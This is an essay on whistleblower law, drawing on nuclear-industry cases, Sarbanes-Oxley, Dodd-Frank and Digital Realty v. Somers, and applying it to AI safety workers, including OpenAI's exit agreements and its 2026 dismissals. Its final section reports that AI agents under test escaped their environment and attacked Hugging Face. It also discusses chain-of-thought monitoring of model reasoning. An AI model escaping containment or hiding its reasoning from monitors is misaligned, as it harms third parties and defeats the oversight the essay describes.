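The argument for the inspectors doesn't transfer easily to AI employees either. The Ninth and Tenth Circuits could treat Mackowiak and Wells almost as part of the regulatory system because NRC rules required their jobs. No federal regulator requires AI companies to employ safety evaluators, so a court would struggle to find that an evaluator's memo to her manager was a step in a government proceeding. Legislators who want to protect that memo would do better to list supervisors in the statute as people to whom employees can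 report. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* says the pending federal bill does this.

### When reporting faults is the job

The employers' best argument was that protection would interfere with ordinary management. The Fifth Circuit reasoned that if the Act protected everything an inspector did in the belief that he was making the plant safer, it would also have to protect the engineers and architects who designed the plant, and eventually every employee, since so many decisions at a nuclear company affect safety. The company would then be unable to discipline any of them over a technical disagreement. The judges called these consequences "limitless". Mackowiak's employer complained that it would have to keep "abrasive, insolent, and arrogant" inspectors as long as they were technically competent.

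The worry is reasonable, because someone who files safety reports every week will always have filed one shortly before being dismissed, whatever the reason for the dismissal. The same would be true of an AI evaluator.

The Ninth Circuit answered that companies were barred only from dismissing inspectors "because they do their jobs too well" and could still act against conduct unrelated to competent inspection. Mackowiak had once red-tagged a tool store without authority while its attendant was away for half an hour, and the court thought this probably deserved no protection. The Tenth Circuit's answer was weaker. It said the Act did not protect people who filed frivolous complaints, but the subsection it cited is about employees who deliberately cause a violation.

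The Fifth Circuit correctly predicted that protection would extend beyond inspectors. In 1987 the Secretary ruled that employees did not need enforcement duties to be protected, according to another part of the US Department of Labor digest. In *Bechtel*, a carpenter named Roy Nichols disagreed with his foreman about where staff should check radioactive tools for contamination. The supervisor responsible for radiation safety agreed with him, but the foreman later picked Nichols for a layoff. The Eleventh Circuit held that questioning a supervisor's safety instructions in this way counted as a complaint.

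Courts and officials limited what counts as a safety report. The Eleventh Circuit agreed with Bechtel that general inquiries about safety were not protected, but said Nichols had gone further by repeatedly raising a particular concern. The Sixth Circuit required an employee's acts to implicate safety "definitively and specifically". In 2013 the Labor Department's review board used that test to reject eight of a plant manager's claimed disclosures, though it noted some doubt about whether the test was right.

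The limit mattered most in the Ninth Circuit's *David Sanders v. Energy Northwest* (2016). Sanders, a maintenance manager, objected when colleagues gave a lower severity grade to an internal report about a departed worker's access badge. He lost his job some months later, officially for approving improper payments. The majority held that his objection was not protected, because the company already knew about the problem and was dealing with it, and he had disagreed about the grade only once. The dissenting judge thought the Act was meant to protect employees who press for a faster or fuller solution to a known safety problem.

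That disagreement matters for AI evaluators, who may argue less about whether a model produced a dangerous answer than about how serious the answer is. Under the majority's approach, an evaluator who wanted a result graded more severely could lose protection because she had already told her manager about it. She may also have no agreed standard to cite, whereas a nuclear inspector can compare a weld with a written specification.

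The burden of proof also limits this protection. A nuclear worker can prove the usual elements of retaliation and still lose if the employer proves that it would have done the same thing anyway. Even Mackowiak did not win outright in the Ninth Circuit. The judges sent his case back because nobody had determined which part of his "bad attitude" consisted of doing his job.

In 1992 Congress made weak complaints easier to dismiss early, but it also made good ones harder for employers to defeat. The Secretary must now dismiss a complaint without investigating it if the worker cannot make an initial showing that his report contributed to the punishment. But the worker now has to prove only that the report was a "contributing" factor, rather than a "motivating" one, and the employer must prove its defence by "clear and convincing evidence" instead of showing that it is more likely than not.

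Nuclear workers also had too little money at stake to have much reason to sue over a trivial disagreement. Nichols lost his job in April 1987 and won in the Eleventh Circuit in April 1995. He received one month's back pay, because the rest of his temporary crew had been laid off within 30 days of when he lost his job. An AI researcher who stands to lose valuable equity would have much more reason to bring a doubtful claim.

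## Finance: Digital Realty v. Somers and the employee dismissed before reaching the regulator

In 1992 Congress settled, with a short amendment, whether the law protected nuclear inspectors who reported concerns only to their employer. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 raised the same question for employees reporting securities violations, and in 2018 the Supreme Court ruled for the employer in Digital Realty v. Somers. Paul Somers had reported his suspicions to senior management but not to the government.

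### Two statutes and their recipients

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. The Supreme Court said in *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers* (2018) that the act's whistleblower section was meant to counter a "corporate code of silence" that discouraged employees from reporting fraud even inside their own companies. The section, reproduced on OSHA's *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)* page, protects an employee who reports to a federal regulator or law enforcement agency, a member or committee of Congress, anyone with supervisory authority over her, or anyone else at the company with authority to investigate or stop misconduct.

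The Act covers a narrower list of subjects. The employee must reasonably believe she is reporting mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a breach of an SEC rule, or a breach of federal law on fraud against shareholders. The Act also applies mainly to companies with publicly traded securities and their subsidiaries and contractors.

The Dodd-Frank Act followed in 2010, after the financial crisis. It set up the SEC's award programme and added a new ban on retaliation, both now in a section of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*. That section defines a whistleblower as someone who provides information about a securities violation "to the Commission", meaning the SEC. It forbids employers to punish a whistleblower for giving the SEC information, for helping with an SEC investigation or case, or for making disclosures that Sarbanes-Oxley and certain other laws require or protect.

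The last item caused the trouble. Sarbanes-Oxley protects a report to a supervisor, so Dodd-Frank seemed to protect one too, but its definition of a whistleblower seemed to leave out anyone who had told only a supervisor. Employees had good reason to care which reading was right:

| | Sarbanes-Oxley | Dodd-Frank |
|---|---|---|
| Covers a report made only to a supervisor | Yes | No, according to the Supreme Court |
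| Deadline for a claim | 180 days | Six years by default, never more than ten |
| First step | Complaint to the Secretary of Labor | Lawsuit in federal district court |
| Route to court | Open if the Secretary has made no final decision after 180 days | Immediate |
| Back pay | The amount owed, with interest | Twice the amount owed, with interest |
| Other relief | Reinstatement, legal costs and other special damages | Reinstatement and legal costs |
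| Advance agreements to arbitrate | Unenforceable | No express ban |

An employee who earned $200,000 a year and spent two years out of work could recover $400,000 in back pay under Sarbanes-Oxley and $800,000 under Dodd-Frank, before interest. Unlike Dodd-Frank, Sarbanes-Oxley compensates for some losses besides pay and keeps an employer from forcing the dispute into private arbitration. But its deadline is harsh, because someone who has just lost her job can easily spend six months looking for another one and negotiating severance.

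### What happened to Somers

From 2010 to 2014, Somers was a vice-president at Digital Realty Trust, which owns and develops data centres. According to Courthouse News, he accused a supervisor of illegally removing some of the company's internal controls, the procedures that guard against error and fraud. He said the company dismissed him shortly after he reported suspected securities violations to senior management. The appeals decided only whether he could bring the claim, not whether his account was true.

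Somers could have contacted the SEC before his dismissal but didn't. He also missed the 180-day deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint, so he sued under Dodd-Frank in a federal court in California. Digital Realty asked the judge to throw out that claim, arguing that he didn't meet the Act's definition of a whistleblower.

The SEC's rules supported Somers. In November 2010 the agency proposed a single definition of "whistleblower" that required a report to the SEC. Its final rules (SEC, 2011) instead had one definition for awards and a looser one for retaliation, which a report to a supervisor could meet if Sarbanes-Oxley protected it. The agency reasoned that the last item in Dodd-Frank's list of protected conduct includes people who report to someone other than the SEC, and it repeated this view in 2015.

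The district judge found the statute ambiguous and accepted the SEC's interpretation, as courts then generally had to when an agency's reading of an unclear law was reasonable. In 2017 a Ninth Circuit panel agreed. The majority thought that applying the definition would narrow the last item "to the point of absurdity", because the item would then protect only people who had reported both internally and to the SEC, which the judges doubted many people did. Judge Owens, dissenting, thought the definition was clear and settled the matter.

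Other appeals courts had already disagreed with each other. The Second Circuit had sided with an employee in *Berman v. Neo@Ogilvy* (2015), also over a dissent. The Fifth Circuit had required a report to the SEC in *Asadi v. G.E. Energy* (2013). Nearly three decades before *Asadi*, the same court had refused to protect the weld inspector at Comanche Peak.

### The definition decides the case

All nine justices ruled for Digital Realty on 21 February 2018. Justice Ginsburg's opinion relies mainly on the instruction that Dodd-Frank's definitions "shall apply" throughout the section. A court must first ask whether the person is a whistleblower, and only then whether the section protects what she did. Somers had told the SEC nothing before his dismissal, so he did not qualify as a whistleblower.

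The Supreme Court found support in another part of the same Act, which protects employees who work on consumer financial products and expressly covers information given to an employer. Because Congress had required reporting to the government in one part but not the other, the justices presumed it meant the two to differ. They also owed the SEC's rule no deference, because the statute was clear.

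The Court denied that its reading made the last item on the list pointless. If an employee tells both the SEC and her manager, and the company dismisses her for telling the manager, Dodd-Frank protects her even if the company never knew about the SEC report. The Court thought such cases were probably common because the SEC has to keep whistleblowers' identities confidential.

The Solicitor General, who argues for the federal government in the Supreme Court and supported Somers, pointed out an odd result of this rule. The employee's report to the SEC and his report to a supervisor need not concern the same matter. An employee dismissed in 2017 for telling a supervisor about accounting fraud might be able to sue because in 2012 he had told the SEC about insider trading at his previous company. Digital Realty accepted this and said Congress might reasonably have wanted such broad protection.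 The Court chose not to discuss the issue at length.

In April 2018, the Ninth Circuit reversed the district judge's decision in *Somers v. Digital Realty Trust Inc* and sent the case back to him.

### The timing argument

Critics of the ruling object mainly that it leaves employees without Dodd-Frank protection between reporting a concern at work and contacting the SEC. Suppose an accountant at a listed company discovers that her division has been recording sales that never happened. On Tuesday she tells her manager, intending to go to the SEC if he does nothing, and on Wednesday the company dismisses her. If she contacts the SEC on Thursday, she still won't have a Dodd-Frank claim over the dismissal, because she wasn't yet a whistleblower under the Act when it happened. If the company had waited until Friday to dismiss her, she could have sued for double back pay, so an employer faces less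 liability if it retaliates before the employee contacts the SEC.

An accountant who knows the law may contact the SEC before she tells anyone at work. The company may then first hear about the false sales from an investigator, although her manager could perhaps have corrected the accounts within a week. NYU's *Bipartisan Bill Offers Needed Reforms to SEC Whistleblower Program* (2025), which supports a bill to reverse the ruling, argues that employees now have an incentive to bypass internal compliance completely, which weakens compliance programmes. JD Supra's *Supreme Court Rules on Whistleblower* says the decision "effectively mandates" a report to the SEC for anyone who wants full protection.

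This argument combines a complaint about fairness with a prediction about behaviour, and the two are in some tension. The ruling is unfair to employees who trust their company and don't know the rule, but it can change the behaviour only of those who do know it, and they can protect themselves by reporting to the regulator first. As more people understand the ruling, the prediction becomes stronger and fewer people are treated unfairly.

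The complaint about fairness has better evidence behind it. Most people probably don't research whistleblower law before telling their boss that something looks wrong. Somers was a vice-president, yet he didn't tell the SEC before he was dismissed, and he missed the Sarbanes-Oxley deadline. Most employees in the False Claims Act cases had also reported internally without any assurance that the law would protect them.

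Even an employee who understands the ruling doesn't have to bypass her company. She can file with the SEC in the morning and tell her manager in the afternoon, and Dodd-Frank will then cover retaliation for telling her manager. The company still hears about the problem early, although it can no longer deal with it before a regulator knows. The SEC also said in 2011 that, in appropriate cases, its staff would describe the allegations to the company and let it investigate and report its findings. So the claim that the company loses its chance to fix the problem is too strong, at least in finance.

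Filing with the SEC first is a lot to ask of an employee who isn't sure. Under the 2011 rules, she had to submit the SEC's form under penalty of perjury, and she needed a lawyer if she wanted to stay anonymous. An accountant who has found strange entries may reasonably want to ask her manager about them before she swears to anything. There may be an innocent explanation, or a mistake he can correct that day. An internal report is most useful in cases like these, and the employee is also least likely to have protected herself by filing first.

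### The Court's answer and Sarbanes-Oxley's

Somers made a version of the timing argument. The Court replied that Congress had wanted people to "tell the SEC" and had offered them money and strong protection for doing so. It saw nothing strange in reserving both for people who had told the SEC. Justices Thomas, Alito and Gorsuch agreed about the text but would not rely on the Senate report that the majority used as evidence of Congress's purpose.

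This account of what Congress wrote is convincing, but it is weaker as a defence of the policy because it doesn't show that leaving internal reporters unprotected brings the SEC more information. Some employees will file with the SEC earlier to gain protection. Others may stay silent because they fear retaliation for raising the matter at work, and the SEC then learns nothing from them.

The Court also cited the Solicitor General's figure that about 80% of the people who received awards in 2016 had reported internally before going to the SEC. It took this as a sign that many employees report to both, so its reading still protected plenty of people. But under that reading, Dodd-Frank would not have protected those award recipients if they had been dismissed after reporting internally and before going to the SEC.

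Sarbanes-Oxley requires auditors and lawyers to report certain information inside the company before they disclose it outside. Somers worried that companies would dismiss them before they could report to the SEC. The Court said that Dodd-Frank would protect them as soon as they also told the SEC, and that Somers had offered nothing to show Congress was concerned about dismissals before then. It added that Congress may have thought Sarbanes-Oxley already protected them well enough.

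That last reply is the best answer to the timing argument. The accountant dismissed on Wednesday has a Sarbanes-Oxley claim because of what she told her manager on Tuesday, even if she hadn't contacted any government office before she lost her job. She has 180 days to complain to the Secretary of Labor. Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Limits Whistleblower Protections Under Dodd-Frank* also told employers that employees who complain internally can still bring a retaliation claim if they file on time. For someone at a public company, *Digital Realty* mostly affects how much she can recover and how long she has to act. The weld inspector in Texas was much worse off because the nuclear statute gave the inspector no claim.

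Employees of private companies are closer to Somers's position, because they may have no claim under Dodd-Frank or Sarbanes-Oxley if they report securities fraud only to a manager. Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation applies to any employer, but it protects only employees who have told the SEC. Sarbanes-Oxley generally doesn't cover employees of a private company unless the company works for a public company or belongs to one. The SEC's looser definition of a whistleblower would not have helped employees whom neither statute covered, because it protected an internal report only where another law, such as Sarbanes-Oxley, already did.

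### Paying people to report internally

The ruling fits badly with the way the SEC runs its award programme. When the agency wrote the 2011 rules, it received more than 240 comment letters and about 1,300 form letters, which disagreed sharply about whether whistleblowers should have to report internally first to qualify for an award. Supporters argued that this would let companies fix problems early and resolve complaints based on misunderstandings. Opponents thought it would expose whistleblowers to retaliation and discourage some from reporting at all.

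The SEC decided not to require whistleblowers to report to their employer first. The agency believed that, under such a requirement, a significant number of people who would have reported to it for a reward would tell nobody. It also wanted to learn of some frauds before the people involved could destroy documents or tamper with witnesses. And it expected companies to build better internal channels if they had to persuade employees to use them.

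The SEC adopted Rule 21F-17, which bars companies from using agreements to stop employees from contacting the agency. It also gave employees a financial incentive to report internally. An employee who does so has 120 days to go to the SEC and still have her internal report's date count when the agency considers her for an award. The agency had proposed 90 days, and some commenters wanted 180 or more.

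Suppose an employee reports a fraud to her company's compliance office on 1 March, and a colleague reports it to the SEC on 1 April. If she files with the SEC by 29 June, it treats her as having come forward on 1 March, before her colleague, even if his tip has already started an investigation. Her information must have been specific and credible enough to start an investigation on its own.

If her company investigates her complaint and gives the SEC the results, the agency also credits her with all of that information when deciding on an award. A suspicion too vague to earn an award on its own could therefore earn one. Telling a supervisor counts if the company's procedures allow employees to report to supervisors first. She may make the internal report before she files with the SEC or at the same time.

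Her conduct can also affect the size of the award, which ranges from 10% to 30% of the money collected. Taking part in the company's internal compliance system can raise the percentage, while interfering with that system or unreasonably delaying her report can lower it. The SEC doesn't penalise people who go straight to the agency, and they can still receive the full 30%.

The 120 days preserve an employee's place in the queue, but if she uses them as the SEC intended and gives her company four months to respond, Dodd-Frank doesn't protect her from retaliation until she files with the SEC. NYU calls it a "dangerous paradox" that the agency gives credit for internal reports that the Act leaves unprotected. She can avoid the problem by reporting to her company and the SEC on the same day, but then she has no use for the grace period.

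Awards are also a poor substitute for protection because few people receive them. In 2025 the SEC denied awards to 275 claimants, more than five times as many as it paid, according to Legal 500's *SEC Whistleblower Awards Are Rebounding And Why Now Is The Time* (2026). An employee whose complaint leads to no large penalty gets no award, but she may lose her job just as quickly. It is also unclear whether someone who never contacts the agency has a right to an award. Foretek (2026), in *Whistleblower Says SEC Rule Shift Cost Him Bounty*, reported that judges on the federal appeals court in Washington appeared split over an anonymous tipster who sought an award without having gone directly to the SEC.

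### What Congress did next

The House of Representatives voted in July 2019 to reverse *Digital Realty*. Thomson Reuters' *Bipartisan Support for Whistleblower Protections* reports that the vote was 410 to 12 and that the US Chamber of Commerce objected, fearing frivolous employment lawsuits and "excessive internal reporting". The objection to internal reporting is curious because, less than a decade earlier, companies had warned that SEC awards would lead employees to report too little internally. But it does reflect a real risk, since an employee who expects to be dismissed might make a doubtful report to gain double back pay and six years to sue.

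The 2019 bill did not become law. Supporters tried again in 2021 with a bill that Zuckerman Law's *Whistleblower Protection Reform Act of 2021 Amendments to Section 21F* sets out. Senators Chuck Grassley and Elizabeth Warren introduced another bill in 2023, then introduced the *SEC Whistleblower Reform Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) on 26 March 2025.

The SEC Whistleblower Reform Act of 2025 would protect employees who report violations to a direct superior, according to *Grassley, Warren Seek to Strengthen SEC Whistleblower Program* (2025), an announcement from Senator Chuck Grassley's office. The bill would also speed up award decisions and make clear that employees can't sign away their rights by agreeing in advance to arbitration. Grassley's office says internal reporters are currently protected only if they go directly to the SEC or certain officials, which is true of Dodd-Frank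 but overlooks Sarbanes-Oxley. As of June 2026, the bill had not moved past referral to the Senate Banking Committee, according to the wtfvote.us bill tracker (*SEC Whistleblower Reform Act of 2025*).

Congress wrote a broader definition of whistleblower into the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, which strengthened protection for people who report that a company has broken money-laundering rules. The Act covers an employee who reports to her employer, the Treasury or the Attorney General, and it expressly includes reports to an employer made as part of her job. Under this definition, employers can't argue that a compliance officer was merely doing her work, as nuclear companies had argued about their inspectors.

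However, the Act didn't change the securities laws, so it would not have helped Somers. Its ban on retaliation also exempts federally insured banks and credit unions, whose employees must rely on older statutes that protect reports to federal agencies. A compliance officer at an ordinary bank is well placed to notice money laundering, but she can't use the new protection if the bank dismisses her for reporting it to her manager.

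### The evaluator under both statutes

In version A of the test case, the evaluator loses her job after warning only her supervisor that a model can help someone make a biological weapon. If the company is private and has no relevant tie to a public one, Sarbanes-Oxley doesn't apply. If it is public, the law covers reports to supervisors, so it doesn't matter that she had no time to contact the government. But her claim still fails because she reported a danger to the public rather than fraud or a breach of an SEC rule.

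Her claim might succeed if the facts were slightly different. Suppose the company had assured investors that it never releases models with this ability, and she reasonably believed that it was about to release this one without correcting the statement. She could then argue that she was reporting fraud against shareholders. Her case would be much stronger if she had mentioned the investors to her supervisor, but an evaluator writing about pathogens probably wouldn't think to do that.

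Dodd-Frank does not protect her in version A, because she had not told the SEC before her dismissal and her warning did not concern a securities violation. If she reports to the SEC in version B, she has told the right agency, but her warning still does not concern a securities violation. If she instead reports to an office that deals with biological weapons, which might understand the warning better, she does not meet Dodd-Frank's definition of a whistleblower.

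## OpenAI, 2024 to 2026: exit agreements, company reporting policies and disputed dismissals

In July 2024, anonymous whistleblowers at OpenAI complained to the SEC, although securities law is a poor fit for a warning about a dangerous model. By then, OpenAI had dismissed a researcher who had warned its board about weak security, and a journalist had revealed contracts that pressed departing employees to keep quiet. In 2026, the company dismissed a safety executive and three more safety researchers. It gave a reason other than the employee's safety concerns for each dismissal, and the employees dispute those reasons.

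### A memo to the board

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems more intelligent than people. In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he had written a memo the year before arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its key secrets. He showed it to colleagues and some of the company's leaders. After a serious security incident several weeks later, he also sent it to board members. According to Aschenbrenner, human resources then gave him an official warning for sending it to the board.

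OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. The dismissals followed an internal investigation, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, but it was not clear what the two had supposedly leaked. Aschenbrenner says he only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* repeats this defence. OpenAI told The New York Times that it appreciated the concerns he had raised but that they had not led to his departure.

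Both accounts could be partly true. A company can object to a real breach of confidentiality and still punish it more harshly because the employee has annoyed his superiors. Aschenbrenner describes something like this, saying OpenAI told him that the memo was the reason it was dismissing him rather than giving him another warning. Under the test that has applied to nuclear workers since 1992, an employee needs to show only that the report contributed to the dismissal, so evidence of such a remark would help him a great deal. But he would first need a statute that covered reports about security. California's section 1102.5 would do so only if he had reasonable cause to believe that the weak security broke a law.

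The episode also shows a limit of reporting to the board. The directors don't run the human resources department, and an employee who bypasses his managers still works for them afterward.

### Exit agreements and the Right to Warn

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign and believed he was giving up equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth.

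Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known the documents allowed it. Vox then published company documents that carried his signature and allowed OpenAI to take back vested equity. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the ban on criticism.

Such a clause can deter criticism without being enforced, so Altman's point that OpenAI had never taken anyone's equity does little to answer the complaint. Suppose a former employee holds equity worth $1 million and thinks there is a 5% chance of losing it if she criticises the company. Speaking out then costs her $50,000 on average and brings her no personal gain. The agreement was also secret, so outsiders couldn't tell whether former employees were silent because they had nothing to say or because they had signed.

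Confidentiality agreements deter people in a similar way, partly because few employees know exactly what the agreements forbid. One AI employee in the OAISIS/Third Opinion survey had believed that reporting to the government would breach such an agreement, a belief that can deter reporting even if the company makes no threat.

Kokotajlo was one of the 13 current and former employees who complained about confidentiality agreements in a public letter in June 2024. They called it *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The signatories came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), and argued that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". They thought ordinary whistleblower protection was insufficient because it focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.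 They asked companies to commit to four principles:

- Companies would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and would not punish critics through their vested equity.
- Companies would provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with "an appropriate independent organization with relevant expertise".
- Current and former employees could raise concerns with all of these and with the public, as long as they protected trade secrets.
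- Companies would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

The signatories accepted that employees should use an adequate anonymous process before going public, but wanted them to remain free to speak publicly until one existed. This resembles an internal-first rule, except that employees could first report to a regulator or an outside expert as well as the board.

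OpenAI replied that it already held regular question-and-answer sessions with the board, gave employees office hours with its leaders, and ran an anonymous "integrity hotline" for employees and contractors, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. That met part of the request, but the signatories had asked for anonymity that employees could verify. Someone who asks a question in a board session is not anonymous, and callers to a company hotline have to trust the company not to identify them.

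### Why a securities regulator

The anonymous complaint to the SEC became public on 13 July 2024. Luskin (2024), writing for a law firm that represents whistleblowers, said the complaint challenged OpenAI's non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements as illegal. Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

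The whistleblowers' main objections were that OpenAI's ban on criticism made no exception for the SEC, and that employees had to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, keep the agreements themselves secret, and give up any government award for reporting. OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed the ban on criticism from its exit papers.

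The SEC's rule suited employees worried about AI safety because they had no AI regulator to complain to, and they could object to a contract without proving that any model was dangerous. The SEC can also act before anyone has tried to report anything. In 2015 it fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 over a statement that threatened employees with discipline if they discussed internal investigations without the legal department's approval, although the SEC knew of no one whom the statement had silenced. The rule also covers private companies like OpenAI. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made employees give up whistleblower awards.

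Still, the rule protects only communication with the SEC about possible securities violations. It would not protect the evaluator in the test case if she called an office that deals with biological weapons, or stop her company from dismissing her for warning her supervisor. It could help her indirectly, because a clause broad enough to stop her from discussing a dangerous model will usually also stop her from talking to the SEC. A company that has to rewrite such a clause may end up with one that deters fewer people from contacting other agencies.

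The complaint also drew Congress's attention to the contracts. Five senators led by Brian Schatz asked Altman about agreements that might keep employees from reporting risks to regulators, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following whistleblower disclosure senators demand answers from OpenAI*. In August Senator Chuck Grassley asked for records of changes to OpenAI's agreements and of employees' requests to disclose information, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of his letter. Grassley later introduced the federal AI whistleblower bill, under which employees could not sign away their protection in a contract.

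### Two published policies

OpenAI published its internal reporting policy in October 2024, a few months after the dispute over its contracts. For a year, it was unusual among AI companies in having made its policy public. When the Future of Life Institute surveyed AI companies for *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), OpenAI could link to a public policy, while xAI and Anthropic said they had policies but had not published them. Anthropic was about to publish its own when Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* compared the companies' approaches in December 2025.

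Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), employees can report concerns to their manager, human resources, any member of the legal team or the Integrity Line, which takes anonymous reports at any hour. The company promises to treat reports confidentially "to the extent possible". In its announcement, OpenAI added that employees have the right to report to government agencies and gave four examples, none of which specialises in AI: the SEC, the California Attorney General and the federal agencies for labour relations and equal employment.

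A version of OpenAI's reporting policy dated 12 January 2026 distinguishes "AI safety concerns" from misconduct and has a separate section on how the company handles them. OpenAI also expects employees to raise concerns through normal, good-faith conversation where they can. This version appeared soon after SB 53, California's frontier AI law, began requiring large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

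Anthropic's policy is narrower. It covers breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments about testing and safeguards for its most capable models. AIWI, a group that campaigns for AI whistleblowers, noted that Anthropic had not yet published the policies it uses for other misconduct. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan, a co-founder. Employees can report anonymously through an outside company's software. AIWI thinks research partners and evaluation organisations can also use the channel.

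Both companies let insiders with a stake in the matter receive the reports. Transformer points out that OpenAI's channels run through its legal team, which would also defend the company if the employee sued. Anthropic's officer is responsible for carrying out the policy whose breach an employee would report. Reports about the officer go to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who sits on the board and is the chief executive's sister. An employee concerned about the chief executive might hesitate to use either channel.

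Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, wants companies to publish how often employees use their reporting channels and how each case ends. Without this information, employees have to judge a channel by rumours about colleagues who used it. OpenAI had not committed to publishing it when Transformer asked in 2025.

### The dismissals of 2026

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive. She had warned that a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT would harm users and that the company's safeguards against child exploitation were not effective enough, according to Demand Progress' *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026), a campaign group's statement that relies on The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexually discriminating against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different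 employees this week*. Little else about the case is public, but it shows how hard it can be to identify retaliation, since an employee can both raise a serious safety concern and face an unrelated complaint from a colleague.

The October dispute began with a method for monitoring AI systems. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and people who read it may notice when a model is planning something it shouldn't. Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang had worked on a 2025 paper about preserving this way of monitoring models, and they later worked on safety at OpenAI. In 2026 they worried that AI companies would adopt new designs in which models did more of their reasoning where people couldn't read it.

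They raised this inside the company first. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint from The Wall Street Journal, reports that in the summer Balesni posted a proposal against such designs in an internal chat channel that included OpenAI's chief scientist. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, had written the proposal. By August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar one, which Balesni says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says he also sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets, after OpenAI had authorised him to speak with Greenblatt about it.

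In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI allowed METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to conduct a limited investigation and made Korbak the technical contact for it. METR hired Greenblatt to help analyse the records. Korbak says he had complained internally that METR would get too little access. He communicated with Greenblatt through OpenAI's chat system and Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

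On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model used a technique that revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. OpenAI dismissed all three on 1 October.

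The three researchers say OpenAI gave them different reasons for their dismissals. Korbak wrote that the company cited the way he communicated with METR, and that "talking to METR was my job", as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said he was told he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. Wang said the company cited her access to an executive's email. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety bodies, the three write that she had received the access for recruiting work and later asked for its removal, and that she then accidentally opened a sensitive message and told the executive within minutes. None of the three received a written explanation. They and Greenblatt deny leaking anything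 to The Information.

OpenAI replied on 9 October in a statement that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* gives at length. The company said its investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and declined to give details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private. It has also said that the three broke its policies more than once, that their use of Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals, and that it had no problem with Wang's access to the email account itself.

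Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. The conflicting explanations, the lack of anything in writing and the timing support the researchers, since they had spent months arguing for limits on model design and for more outside scrutiny. But a real leak had taken place, and the company was entitled to look for its source. Korbak and colleagues note that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition for slower AI development, so public criticism alone probably doesn't explain why the company picked these three. Neither side can use the self-deleting messages as evidence of whether the researchers kept OpenAI's secrets.

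Zvi observes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers. Their belief is better evidence of OpenAI's reputation than of what happened. Under a statute like the one for nuclear whistleblowers, if the researchers showed that their safety reports had contributed to the dismissals, OpenAI would have to prove its defence instead of keeping its reasons private.

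*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October with 11 sets of questions, including what the researchers had shared and why that justified dismissal. They also asked him to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information.

The lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had told executives, months before the attack on Hugging Face, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. Nobody has reported that OpenAI punished these two employees. If the account is right, people who could have acted received an accurate warning through the internal channel, and it still didn't prevent the attack. A law against retaliation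 would not have changed that, but a second report to someone outside the company might have, if anyone outside had the job of receiving it.

### Outside evaluators as recipients

METR is neither a supervisor nor a government body, so most whistleblower laws do not protect reports made to it. Korbak's employer told him to talk to METR, but that instruction did not give him a legal right to do so. An employer decides what a job includes and can later say that an employee went too far, as happened to Charles Atchison at Comanche Peak.

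The gap also affects employees who have made protected reports, because the company can defend itself by citing an unprotected conversation about the same problem. Korbak complained internally that METR would get too little access. If a statute covered that complaint, he would still have to show that it contributed to his dismissal, while OpenAI could point to his conversations with METR, which the statute would not cover.

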